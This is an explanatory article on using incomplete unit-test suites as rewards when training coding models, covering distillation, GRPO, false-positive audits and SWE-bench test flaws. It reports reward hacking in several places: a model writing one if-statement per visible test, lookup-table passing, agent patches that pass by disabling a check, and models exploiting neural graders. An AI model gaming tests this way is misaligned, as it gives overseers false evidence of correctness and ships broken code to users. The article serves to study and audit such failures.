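# Incomplete unit tests as a reward for training coding models beyond their teachers

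## Unit tests as rewards, and what it means to surpass a teacher

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's author expects. A test suite is the full set of these tests for one program. Programmers use tests to catch mistakes. Developers of coding models, the language models that write programs, also use them in training by running the model's programs against a suite and reinforcing those that pass. The model in training is often a *student* that has first learned from the answers of a stronger model, its *teacher*. Training a student on a teacher's outputs, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word), is called distillation. Later in training, the reward comes from the tests rather than the teacher, so the student can end up passing more tests than its teacher does.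 Whether it then writes better programs depends largely on what the tests miss.

### Three tests and a wrong program

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) introduced MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with three tests each. Problem 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a given character from a string. These are its tests:

```python
assert remove_Occ("hello", "l") == "heo"
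assert remove_Occ("abcda", "a") == "bcd"
assert remove_Occ("PHP", "P") == "H"
```

And this program passes all three:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, c):
    return s.replace(c, "")
```

It deletes every occurrence of the character. In each test string the character appears exactly twice, so "first and last" and "all" pick out the same letters. A longer string exposes the mistake: for "hellolloll" and "l" the right answer is "helollol", and the program returns "heoo". Every solution that the paper's best model produced for this problem had the same flaw, and every one passed. (From harder tests on a sample of 50 problems, the authors put the share of "solved" problems with this kind of hidden failure at very roughly 12%.)

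The error can be subtler than a misread task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution to a problem that asks for the common elements of two lists, in sorted order. The solution passes the problem's original tests, but after sorting the elements correctly, it converts them in its last line to a set, a data type that does not preserve order.

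### What a finite suite can establish

A program is correct if it gives an acceptable output for every input its specification allows. A test suite checks only a finite list of inputs, so a program can always pass by looking up the expected outputs for those inputs in a table, even if it returns nonsense for everything else.

Adding tests shrinks the problem but rarely removes it. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, checking them all would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that this is slightly too strong: a function with few possible inputs can be checked completely, and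 a passed test does prove the program right on the input it tried. Most programs worth training a model on have far too many possible inputs for these exceptions to help.

Dijkstra's remedy was to reason about the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Formal verification does this with mathematical proof. But Rice's theorem, from 1951, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it is correct, and Liu and colleagues note that verification is already hard in narrow domains, let alone for arbitrary benchmark problems.

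So a suite can err in two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong program that the suite accepts, like the one-line function above. A *false negative* is a correct program that the suite rejects, usually because the tests require something that the task description doesn't state. Some MBPP problems, for example, had a reference solution that truncated a decimal number to an integer, and a test that expected the integer. A program that returned the exact value would fail, although nothing in the task forbade it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* that a suite should be *sound*, meaning that it agrees with a correct reference solution, and *discriminative*, meaning that it fails plausible wrong ones. A suite with very easy tests can be sound and still accept almost any program.

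### Why trainers use tests all the same

The alternatives to unit tests are worse for most purposes. Comparing the student's text with a reference solution takes little computation, but two programs can do the same thing with little wording in common, and *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* found almost no correlation between BLEU, a standard text-similarity score, and whether a program worked. Human review is slow and expensive. A second neural network can grade the programs, but according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on the reasoning model of that name, the company DeepSeek decided against one for reasoning tasks because it had observed that models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the grader takes computing power. It ran the code against predefined test cases instead.

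No person has to judge a test result, and the result is hard to dispute because the program either returned "heo" or it did not. Running the tests is quick for short contest problems but less so for larger software projects. *DeepSeek-R1* gives long evaluation times as the reason for doing little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks.

For several thousand contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs, then filtered the results twice. The researchers first used known correct submissions to remove invalid tests, which guards against false negatives. From the remaining tests, they selected ones that caught known incorrect submissions, which guards against false positives, but only for the kinds of mistakes in those submissions. A student model may learn to make other kinds of mistakes that the tests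 don't catch.

### The imitation stage

Training in the two-stage scheme begins with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's written solutions. The trainer gives the teacher a set of tasks, collects its programs and usually keeps only those that pass the tests. Xu and colleagues build their imitation baseline in this way from the samples of a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The student then sees each task description D together with the teacher's program, token by token, and training minimises

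$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, D)$$

where w_t is the token that the teacher wrote at position t. In words: at every position, make the teacher's next token more probable.

Nothing in this formula rewards the student for writing a better program than the teacher's. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human examples cap the performance of a model that learns to replicate them, and the same reasoning applies to examples from a teacher model. The cap is a little loose, since a student that learns only from the teacher's successful attempts may do better than the teacher's average attempt. The filter can also let incorrect programs through. If the teacher wrote the one-line `remove_Occ`, it passed, and the student learns from it as a model answer.

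Imitation prepares the student for reinforcement learning. A reward for passing tests can only reinforce something the student already does occasionally, and *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that on hard tasks most attempts earn zero and give little guidance. Imitation is not strictly necessary, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, on the hypothesis that human examples would narrow what it explored. But R1-Zero started from a 671-billion-parameter base model, and a small student has much less to start from.

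### Reinforcement learning on the student's own rollouts

Now the student writes the programs. For each task it samples a group of attempts, called rollouts, and the trainer runs every one against the suite. The simplest test reward is binary. For a program C and a suite T of inputs I_j with expected outputs O_j,

$$R(C, T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Exec}(C, I_j) = O_j \text{ for every test in } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

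where Exec(C, I_j) is what the program returns when it runs on that input. A program that fails one test out of fifty earns the same zero as a program that does not start. (A pass-rate reward pays the share of tests passed instead.) Xu and colleagues write this formula for an "assumed ideal test suite", and the assumption carries a great deal of weight. With a real suite, R is 1 for correct programs and for false positives alike.

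The reward then has to become a change in the model. A common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which scores each rollout against the others on the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group and A_i is the *advantage*. Subtracting the mean shows whether a rollout did better than the student usually does on this task, and dividing by the standard deviation puts tasks of different difficulty on the same scale. Training makes the tokens in a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Two further terms in the full method limit the size of each update and penalise drift from a reference copy of the model. Older methods needed a second network, often about as large as the student, to estimate the expected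 reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average as the estimate.

With a binary reward and 16 rollouts per task, the number that *DeepSeek-R1* uses, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Rollouts that pass | Advantage of a passing rollout | Advantage of a failing rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 of 16 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 of 16 | no signal | no signal |

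Training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard task. If that success is a false positive, training reinforces it just as strongly and makes the fifteen programs that rightly failed slightly less probable. A false negative gives a correct program a negative advantage whenever another rollout in its group passes. Dividing by the standard deviation also has critics. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, and that removing it would give less weight to the rare successes on hard tasks, which may be the most instructive.

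Xu and colleagues' results give a sense of what the second stage can add. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which passed the tests on 14.36% of the problems in TACO, a programming benchmark, in a single attempt. Further imitation raised that to 18.92%, and reinforcement learning from the same starting point raised it to 24.09%. Both runs also taught the model to write tests, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding it for solving problems. Still, the model had moved past what imitation gave it, and the test suite now limited it.

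### From CodeRL to DeepSeek-R1

AlphaCode, a 2022 contest-programming system, used tests to filter its samples but did not learn from the results, as the survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) observes. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turned test results into a graded reward: −1.0 for a program that does not compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that fails any test and +1.0 for one that passes them all. A 770-million-parameter model was first trained to imitate reference programs, then trained with this reward and a second network that predicted test outcomes and assigned credit to individual tokens. It solved 2.69% of the problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt, a record at the time. A successor in 2023 combined execution results with scores for how closely a program's structure matched the reference. *DeepSeek-R1* dropped most of these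 components and used GRPO with rule-based rewards for code. It describes its dataset as 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub. The finished model was then distilled into smaller ones.

### Three claims about a student and its teacher

The claim that a student model surpassed its teacher can mean that the student passes more tests, writes correct programs more often, or writes better code. People conflate these meanings, but each needs its own evidence.

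Showing that the student **passes more tests** only requires running both models on the same tasks under the same conditions. Neither model should have access to the tests while writing code, and neither should have been trained on the tasks. Both must get the same number of attempts. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. A small lead means little on a small benchmark. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes HumanEval, a standard benchmark, as 164 problems, so a lead of two percentage points there is about three problems.

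**Correct more often** is a claim about how programs behave on inputs that nobody has tested yet. Suppose that, on 1,000 tasks, the suite accepts 600 of the teacher's programs, of which 30 are wrong, and 650 of the student's, of which 100 are wrong. The student leads by five points on the tests but is right on only 550 tasks to the teacher's 570. False negatives can also make the student look better than it is, if it has only learned the tests' unstated conventions. A test score can support the claim only if the suite errs about equally for both models, and there is little reason to expect that, because the student's training selected for whatever the suite accepts. In a small experiment in *Dr. Boot* (2025), a model that learned from its own successful outputs began to write a separate if-statement for each of the three tests it could see.

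Even between models with no such history, the errors in their scores may not cancel out. Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764.1. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored higher than it on the larger suite. Evidence that one model is more correct than another therefore has to come from outside the reward, either from a much stronger test suite not used in training or from a careful check of accepted and rejected programs from both models.

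**Better code** has the qualities a competent reviewer wants beyond passing the tests: correct behaviour on untested cases, no damage elsewhere in the project, readability, maintainability and security. Two programs that return the same outputs earn the same reward, even if one is so hard to follow that the next programmer will have to rewrite it. The natural way to measure these qualities is to have reviewers compare programs without knowing which model wrote them, and to check for security flaws and breakage in surrounding code. If reviewers see only tasks that both models solved correctly, they can judge readability separately from correctness, but they will miss the tasks on which the student's program passed the tests but was wrong.

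## Measuring how many wrong programs a test suite accepts

A trainer can check a test suite before using it as a reward by running it on programs whose correctness is already known. The audit goes like this:

1. For each task, collect wrong programs and correct programs. Leave out any that helped someone write or select the tests.
2. Run all of them against the suite, under the time limits that training will use.
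3. For each task, compute both error rates:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong programs accepted}}{\text{all wrong programs}} \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = \frac{\text{correct programs rejected}}{\text{all correct programs}}$$

4. Read a sample of the programs on which the suite and the label disagree, because either may be mistaken.
5. Repair or drop the tasks on which either rate is too high.

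The exclusion in step 1 matters for suites like DeepSeek's because rerunning the incorrect submissions used to select the tests would give a false-positive rate near zero, regardless of the suite's quality.

Step 3 measures both rates because a suite that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero. Many suites in CodeContests, a widely used training set of contest problems, come close to this. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) audited the set with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong human submissions per problem, 1.72 million in all, which took more than 300 million program runs. On over 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the suite rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions and at least 90% of the correct ones. These suites would have ranked among the best in the set if the audit had used only wrong programs.

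Wang and colleagues found two main causes. First, only 67.1% of the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests satisfied the constraints in their problem statements, so correct programs crashed or printed meaningless output on the rest. Second, some problems have many right answers, such as listing tasks so that each comes after those it depends on, but the suite compared every output with a single stored answer. The researchers wrote new tests and added checking programs for these problems. The new suites had about 25 tests per problem instead of 101, but they reached 90% accuracy on both correct and wrong programs for over 80% more problems.

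### Two quantities called the false-positive rate

Suppose that a trainer has no labelled programs, and instead reads 200 randomly chosen programs that the suite accepted. If 24 turn out to be wrong, the wrong share of accepted programs is 12%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion p found in n cases, with z = 1.96:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

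For 24 out of 200, the interval is about 8% to 17%. The formula assumes independent draws, but ten rollouts on one task often contain the same mistake, so it is safer to read one program from each of 200 tasks.

The 12% is not the false-positive rate, because it leaves out the wrong programs that the suite rejected. Here are two cases with the same 200 accepted programs, supposing for now that every rejected program is wrong:

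| | Model wrote 250 programs | Model wrote 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of which wrong | 200, of which 24 | 200, of which 24 |
| Rejected | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 12% | 12% |
| False-positive rate | 24/74 = 32% | 24/824 = 2.9% |

The trainer should also read some of the rejected programs. If 5% of the 800 are correct, the false-positive rate barely changes (24/784, or 3.1%), but the suite has rejected 40 of 216 correct programs, a false-negative rate of 18.5%.

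The general relation, for a model that writes correct programs a share *a* of the time and a suite with false-positive rate *f* and false-negative rate *g*, is

$$\text{wrong share of accepted programs} = \frac{(1-a)f}{(1-a)f + a(1-g)}$$

When f is 5% and g is zero, the wrong share is 4.8% for a model that is right 50% of the time, 31% for one that is right 10% of the time, and 83% for one that is right 1% of the time. So a wrong share measured for one model doesn't apply to another, and one measured on easy tasks doesn't apply to hard ones.

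Papers use "false-positive rate" for both quantities, so it is safest to check the denominator. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), it means the share of accepted programs that are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of wrong programs that the suite accepts, which is also the meaning here. Wang and colleagues report a true negative rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the false-positive rate in this sense. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports precision, and subtracting that from 100% gives the share of accepted programs that are wrong. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) calls a buggy program that passes its tests a false *negative*, because it counts detecting a bug as the positive result.

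### AlphaCode's hand checks and EvalPlus

The AlphaCode team was among the first to measure how many wrong model-written programs a test suite accepts. For each dataset, they picked 50 problems where their one-billion-parameter model had passed the tests and read one accepted solution to each.

| Suite | Tests per problem | Wrong share of accepted programs | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 60% | 70% |
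| HumanEval | 7.77 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with generated tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

These figures do not mean that APPS accepts 60% of wrong programs. The model had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem, 200 at each HumanEval problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. With that many attempts, even a weak model is likely to find any gap in the tests. The sample is also small. The 4% is two programs out of fifty, and its Wilson interval runs from 1% to 13%. Still, the fall from 62% to 4% is too large to be chance.

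The team made the extra tests by altering existing inputs, such as by changing an integer or swapping characters, and kept an input only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output on it. They also dropped evaluation problems with too few tests or only one distinct output, so that a program could not pass by always printing "YES". But they read only accepted programs, so their check could not find correct programs that the suite rejects. It also covered only the small validation split, whereas Wang and colleagues audited problems from across the dataset three years later.

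In 2023, Liu and colleagues used a framework called EvalPlus to enlarge HumanEval's tests with inputs written by a language model and altered copies of existing inputs. Assertions in the code filter out inputs that a problem does not allow, and the researchers also corrected faulty reference solutions (*EvalPlus Poster*). When they rescored 26 models, the largest drops in pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts passes) ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Most of the added tests were redundant, since a version 47 times smaller caught wrong programs about as well, with less than twice as many tests per problem as the original HumanEval.

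### Where to get wrong programs

**Failed human submissions** are plentiful for contest problems, and the contest site has already judged them. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) collected 100,000 from Codeforces, each with its type of error and the number of the test it failed on. Programs that fail on later tests generally have subtler mistakes, so an auditor can use these records to pick hard cases. Hort and Moonen gathered 288,617 inputs that break submitted solutions, along with the code of 2,196 of those solutions. Tasks drawn from real software projects rarely have archives like these, so audits of the SWE-bench benchmarks had to use other methods.

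**Samples from a model** are closer than human programs to what the reward will score in training, and they contain different mistakes. He and colleagues found that 30.0% of the wrong programs written by three models failed by exceeding the time limit, against 14.9% of the wrong human programs. In their example of a slow program that tests can miss, the task is to add up the lengths of the paths from every node of a tree to its root, and a naive program walks each path separately. Randomly generated trees are shallow, so the program finishes quickly on them. It times out only on a large tree shaped like a single long chain, which a random generator will almost never produce.

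The next table shows what share of accepted programs were wrong on the harder contest problems in the same study (level 4 and above on a seven-level scale). A language model wrote TACO's tests directly, while the tests in HardTests come mostly from generator programs, some of which are designed to catch slow or careless solutions.

| Who wrote the programs | TACO tests | CodeContests tests | HardTests tests |
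|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82% | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66% | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 42% | 18% |
| Human contestants | 38% | 43% | 36% |

All three models attempted the same problems, so the fall from 82% to 37% under TACO's tests comes from the programs, not the tests. The human row covers a different set of problems, but it still shows why the source of the programs matters when choosing between suites. With human programs of all difficulties, the wrong share was slightly lower under TACO's tests (19%) than under HardTests (21%). With programs from the 7B model, it was 39% under TACO's tests and 21% under HardTests. An auditor who used only human submissions would have seen little reason to prefer HardTests on this measure. The second error rate did favor HardTests, which rejected 7% of the correct human programs, while TACO's tests rejected 19%.

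The drawback of model samples is that someone has to label them. When He et al. had no access to the official tests, they submitted their samples to the contest site. Where no such judge exists, auditors often keep programs that pass a small suite and fail a larger one, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) did with samples from Claude Haiku 4.5. That paper notes that the defects in these programs are harder to catch, because the small suite has already caught the easy ones. Such programs are good for finding gaps in a test suite, but the suite's error rate on them can't be taken as its error rate on all wrong programs.

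**Deliberately altered code** needs only one correct program per task. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the suite on the altered version, called a mutant. The share of mutants that fail is the suite's mutation score. (The AlphaCode team and Liu and colleagues mutated test *inputs*, which is a different technique.) Here is a correct solution to the `remove_Occ` problem:

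```python
def remove_Occ(s, c):
    s = s.replace(c, "", 1)
    i = s.rfind(c)
    return s[:i] + s[i+1:] if i >= 0 else s
```

Deleting the `, 1` makes the function remove every occurrence of the character, which is the mistake the language model made. Changing `rfind` to `find` makes it remove the first two occurrences instead of the first and last. Both mutants pass all three MBPP tests, so a mutation test would have flagged this suite even without any wrong submissions.

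Some mutants behave the same as the original program, though. Changing `i >= 0` to `i > -1` has no effect, so no test can catch it, and no general procedure can find all such cases. Mutants also stay close to a correct program, so they seldom reproduce the mistakes a model makes when it solves the wrong problem or uses a slow algorithm. A high mutation score is therefore weaker evidence that a test suite rejects wrong programs than a low false-positive rate on the model's own incorrect programs.

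Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, is an even weaker measure. The first MBPP test alone runs every line of the function above and of both faulty mutants, so all three have 100% coverage. A line can run without revealing its bug, which may appear only for certain values. Coverage also doesn't detect missing code, so a program with no code for handling empty lists can still score 100%. He and colleagues note that high coverage makes finding faults more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They also note that coverage is poorly suited to reinforcement learning because it is specific to one program, whereas training runs hundreds of different programs per problem.

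### When the labels are wrong

Official verdicts also come from test suites, which miss some bugs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) used coding agents to write new tests for 20,375 C++ submissions, covering 106 problems, that the official suites of the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Tests from one agent exposed verified bugs in 589 submissions, or 2.9%. Pooling five auditing configurations raised the count to at least 906, or 4.4%. An auditor who treats accepted submissions as correct will therefore count some correct rejections as false negatives.

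Larger suites have the opposite problem of rejecting correct programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined all 2,821 rollouts in one part of its experiment that a weak suite had rewarded and a larger suite rejected. Over four versions of the rules for sorting these rollouts, with each rule approved by a person, the share verified as wrong programs fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. The other rejections were due to invalid inputs, unstated conventions about the output, limits on time and memory, or extra tests that rejected correct code. When every training run scored zero on a task's extra tests, the tests were not always broken, because separate runs could share the same wrong convention. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* reports that the problem descriptions in the EvalPlus suites often do not specify what the hidden tests require. Some of the fall in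 scores that Liu and colleagues measured may therefore be due to the new tests rather than to wrong programs.

Even audited suites need auditing again. *CodeHacker* (2026) retested 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, and first had to refine the programs that check inputs and outputs, because some of the original output checkers gave false verdicts. *AetherCode* (2025) reports that its suites accept all the correct solutions its researchers collected and reject all the wrong ones. But if a suite rejects all 100 wrong solutions to a problem, the Wilson interval for its false-positive rate still extends to 3.7%, even assuming that nobody used those solutions to design the tests.

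### A filter that limits lost correct solutions

Adding tests lowers the false-positive rate but can raise the false-negative rate, so a trainer needs a rule for when to stop. Chambon and colleagues published such a rule in July 2026. They started with 3,928 CodeContests problems for which they had rerun human Python solutions to confirm the labels. A language model then wrote programs that generate inputs, and the researchers used the outputs on which at least two verified human solutions agreed as the expected outputs.

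When a solution labelled correct fails one of these new tests, the test may be invalid, the solution may have a bug that nobody had noticed, or the problem may allow several answers. The researchers handle this with filters at three levels:

- **Tests.** They remove a generated test if more than 20% of the correct solutions time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different answer. The worst tests go first. The timeout filter may remove at most 25% of a problem's generated tests, and the second filter at most 30% of what remains.
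- **Solutions.** A "correct" solution that fails the filtered suite loses its label, and a "wrong" solution that passes it no longer serves as a known-wrong example.
- **Problems.** A problem stays only if it keeps at least five correct solutions, loses no more than 25% of those it had, and has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. They compute this rate over the original set of wrong solutions, so that a problem cannot look clean merely because its hardest wrong solutions have dropped out.

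Before any of this filtering, on 257 problems from a random sample, the new tests cut the mean false-positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%, while the share of correct solutions accepted fell from 99.99% to 89.98%. The median false-positive rate had been only 0.60% to begin with, so a minority of problems accounted for most of the errors, and a single average over the dataset would have hidden them. The researchers also inspected individual problems by hand:

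| Problem | False-positive rate, before and after | Correct solutions accepted, before and after | Finding and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.91% → 0.00% | 100% → 98.28% | three "correct" solutions had bugs; kept |
| 77 | 20.28% → 3.00% | 100% → 80.52% | hard problem with poorly tested subtleties; kept |
| 20 | 0.00% → 0.00% | 100% → 92.67% | new tests found real bugs; kept |
| 67 | 5.26% → 0.00% | 100% → 11.76% | inputs too slow for most correct solutions; removed |
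| 88 | 1.99% → 0.00% | 100% → 18.18% | tests too aggressive even after filtering; removed |

Problem 77 passes the rule even though 30 of its 154 solutions labelled correct fail the new suite, because that loss is under the limit. If all 30 have real bugs, the suite has improved without rejecting any correct solutions, but if all 30 are in fact correct, its false-negative rate is now 19.5%. The researchers' inspection favoured the first reading, but the problem passes either way. They deliberately avoided a stricter limit because it would remove the hard problems on which better tests matter most. Some limit is still needed because Problems 67 and 88 look like complete successes when judged on false positives alone.

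The filtering left 3,061 problems. Some of the removed problems had test suites that could not be repaired. For problem 24, the original suite accepted 60.98% of wrong solutions, and the model produced no usable new tests. The 5% limit applies only to mistakes that human contestants made in Python. Because the suites in He and colleagues' study performed so differently on human and model programs, a trainer who adopts this rule should add the student model's own wrong programs to the audit.

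## What audits of the SWE-bench benchmarks found

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, is the best-studied collection of tasks from real software projects. It was built from 2,294 resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, auditors usually start with only one solution known to be correct, the change that the project's developers accepted. Trainers also build practice tasks in the SWE-bench format, so flaws in the format affect training rewards as well as benchmark scores.

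### Grading a repository-level task

The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, which is a set of edits to that code. The grader applies the patch, adds the tests from the original pull request (the package of code and tests in which a developer proposed the real fix) and checks two lists:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. They check that the patch resolves the issue.
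- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken something else.

The model never sees the tests, and its patch counts as a success only if every test on both lists passes. The score therefore has the same form as a binary test reward.

Two later versions changed the choice of tasks but kept this procedure. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers helped OpenAI review 1,699 tasks and select 500 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). They looked specifically for tests that might reject valid solutions. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its fixes are longer, and each task adds written requirements to the issue.

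### Tests written for one fix

A developer who writes tests for a pull request already has the fix and only has to confirm that it works. The tests can therefore call the fix's functions by name, and the developer needn't anticipate different solutions or ones that almost work. As a result, the same test suite can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones.

One SWE-bench Verified task is to make the tool pylint show Python type hints in the diagrams it draws. The developers' fix happened to include a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import. Its name does not appear in the issue. If a patch draws the diagrams correctly but has no function of that name, the import fails before any test runs.

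A task from the plotting library seaborn has the opposite problem. The issue asks a curve-fitting function to cope with missing values in its inputs x and y, but the original test covers only the case in which both have missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed. It passed, although it fails whenever only x has a gap. (An agent here is a language model that edits files and runs commands over many steps.)

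### Wrong patches that passed

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found the seaborn error by having GPT-4o write additional tests. They ran these on the developers' fix and on patches that agents had submitted to public leaderboards. Where a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were at fault. They found gaps in the tests for 36 tasks across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. Of these tasks, 26 were in Verified and had passed the developers' review. On those 26 tasks, 92 of 584 accepted patches (15.7%) were wrong. Because this share covers only tasks with known gaps, it overstates the share of wrong patches across the whole benchmark.

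The grader also relies on a program that reads the test log to work out which tests passed, and this program sometimes mistook a line of commentary for the name of a test. After UTBoost corrected it, the count of wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified rose from 92 to 169. A trainer who audits a suite should check the log reader too.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's grader runs only the test files that the pull request changed. When the researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed. Running these extra tests takes more computing time but doesn't require writing new ones.

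They then had a language model write tests on which an agent's patch and the developers' fix give different results. It succeeded for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. One of them concerned the algebra library sympy, which refused to create an ordinary point when automatic evaluation was off, complaining that the coordinates were imaginary. Slightly simplified, these are the three conditions for raising that error:

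```python
# original: wrongly true whenever evaluation is off
any(im(c) for c in coords)

# agent's patch: never true when evaluation is off
evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords)

# developers' fix: true only if an imaginary part is known to be non-zero
any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords)
```

The agent's patch stops the false alarm by switching off the alarm, so the library now accepts points that really do have imaginary coordinates.

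A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, so Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in dispute. Half of the wrong patches had broken something unrelated to the issue. They estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, based on extrapolating from the 22 and adding failures found only by the project's own tests. Because they read only 77 patches, the estimate could range from roughly 8% to 14% from sampling error alone. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the estimate would be about 31%.

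A larger audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), followed in March 2026. It examined 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. For each fix, GPT-5 wrote tests for related lines of code that the existing tests did not reach. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The new suites rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches (19.8%), with at least one rejection on 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

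Some of the new tests were too strict. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose added tests depended on details of the developers' fix. They rewrote these tests before reporting their results. If they had dropped the 53 tasks instead, the suites would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. The team calls the 53 tasks a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, that is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches rejected, which nobody has measured for these suites.

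| Audit | Patches examined | How it looked for wrong patches | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2024 manual check | 251, from one agent | People read them | 12.75% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, first step | 877, from three agents | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, full estimate | the same 877 | Generated tests, then reading a sample | about 11% |
| UTBoost tests, rerun in 2026 | 11,041, from 30 agents | Tests written by GPT-4o | 1.0% |
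| SWE-ABS | the same 11,041 | Tests aimed at plausible wrong patches | 19.8% |

*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports the manual check, which used the original SWE-bench. The last two rows cover the same patches, so the gap between them comes entirely from the tests. A low error count is poor evidence that a test suite is sound, because a weak search also finds few errors.

The 19.8% may still be too high, because a test has to pass or fail every patch, even one that a careful reader would leave undecided. In one SWE-ABS example, 25 patches don't convert a database password to text before passing it on, so they fail a new test in which the password is a number. The researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the patches are wrong.

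### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI asked why models fail these tasks, and mostly found the opposite error. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had selected 138 of the 500 tasks, those that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. OpenAI puts the flawed share at 59.4% or more, which comes to 82 tasks:

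- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were *narrow*, meaning that they enforced a particular implementation, as in the pylint example.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were *wide*, meaning that they checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One sympy pull request fixed three issues with the same function, but the task describes only one of them while the tests cover all three.
- The other 7 tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous flaws.

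Narrow and wide tests both reject correct patches. OpenAI had no category for shallow tests, and the tasks it selected were unlikely to have them, because o3 would usually pass a task that accepts half-finished patches. The 59.4% therefore consists almost entirely of tasks with false negatives. It isn't evidence that the tests are incomplete in the sense that matters for overfitting, and it can't be generalized to the other 362 tasks, which OpenAI did not audit. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark.

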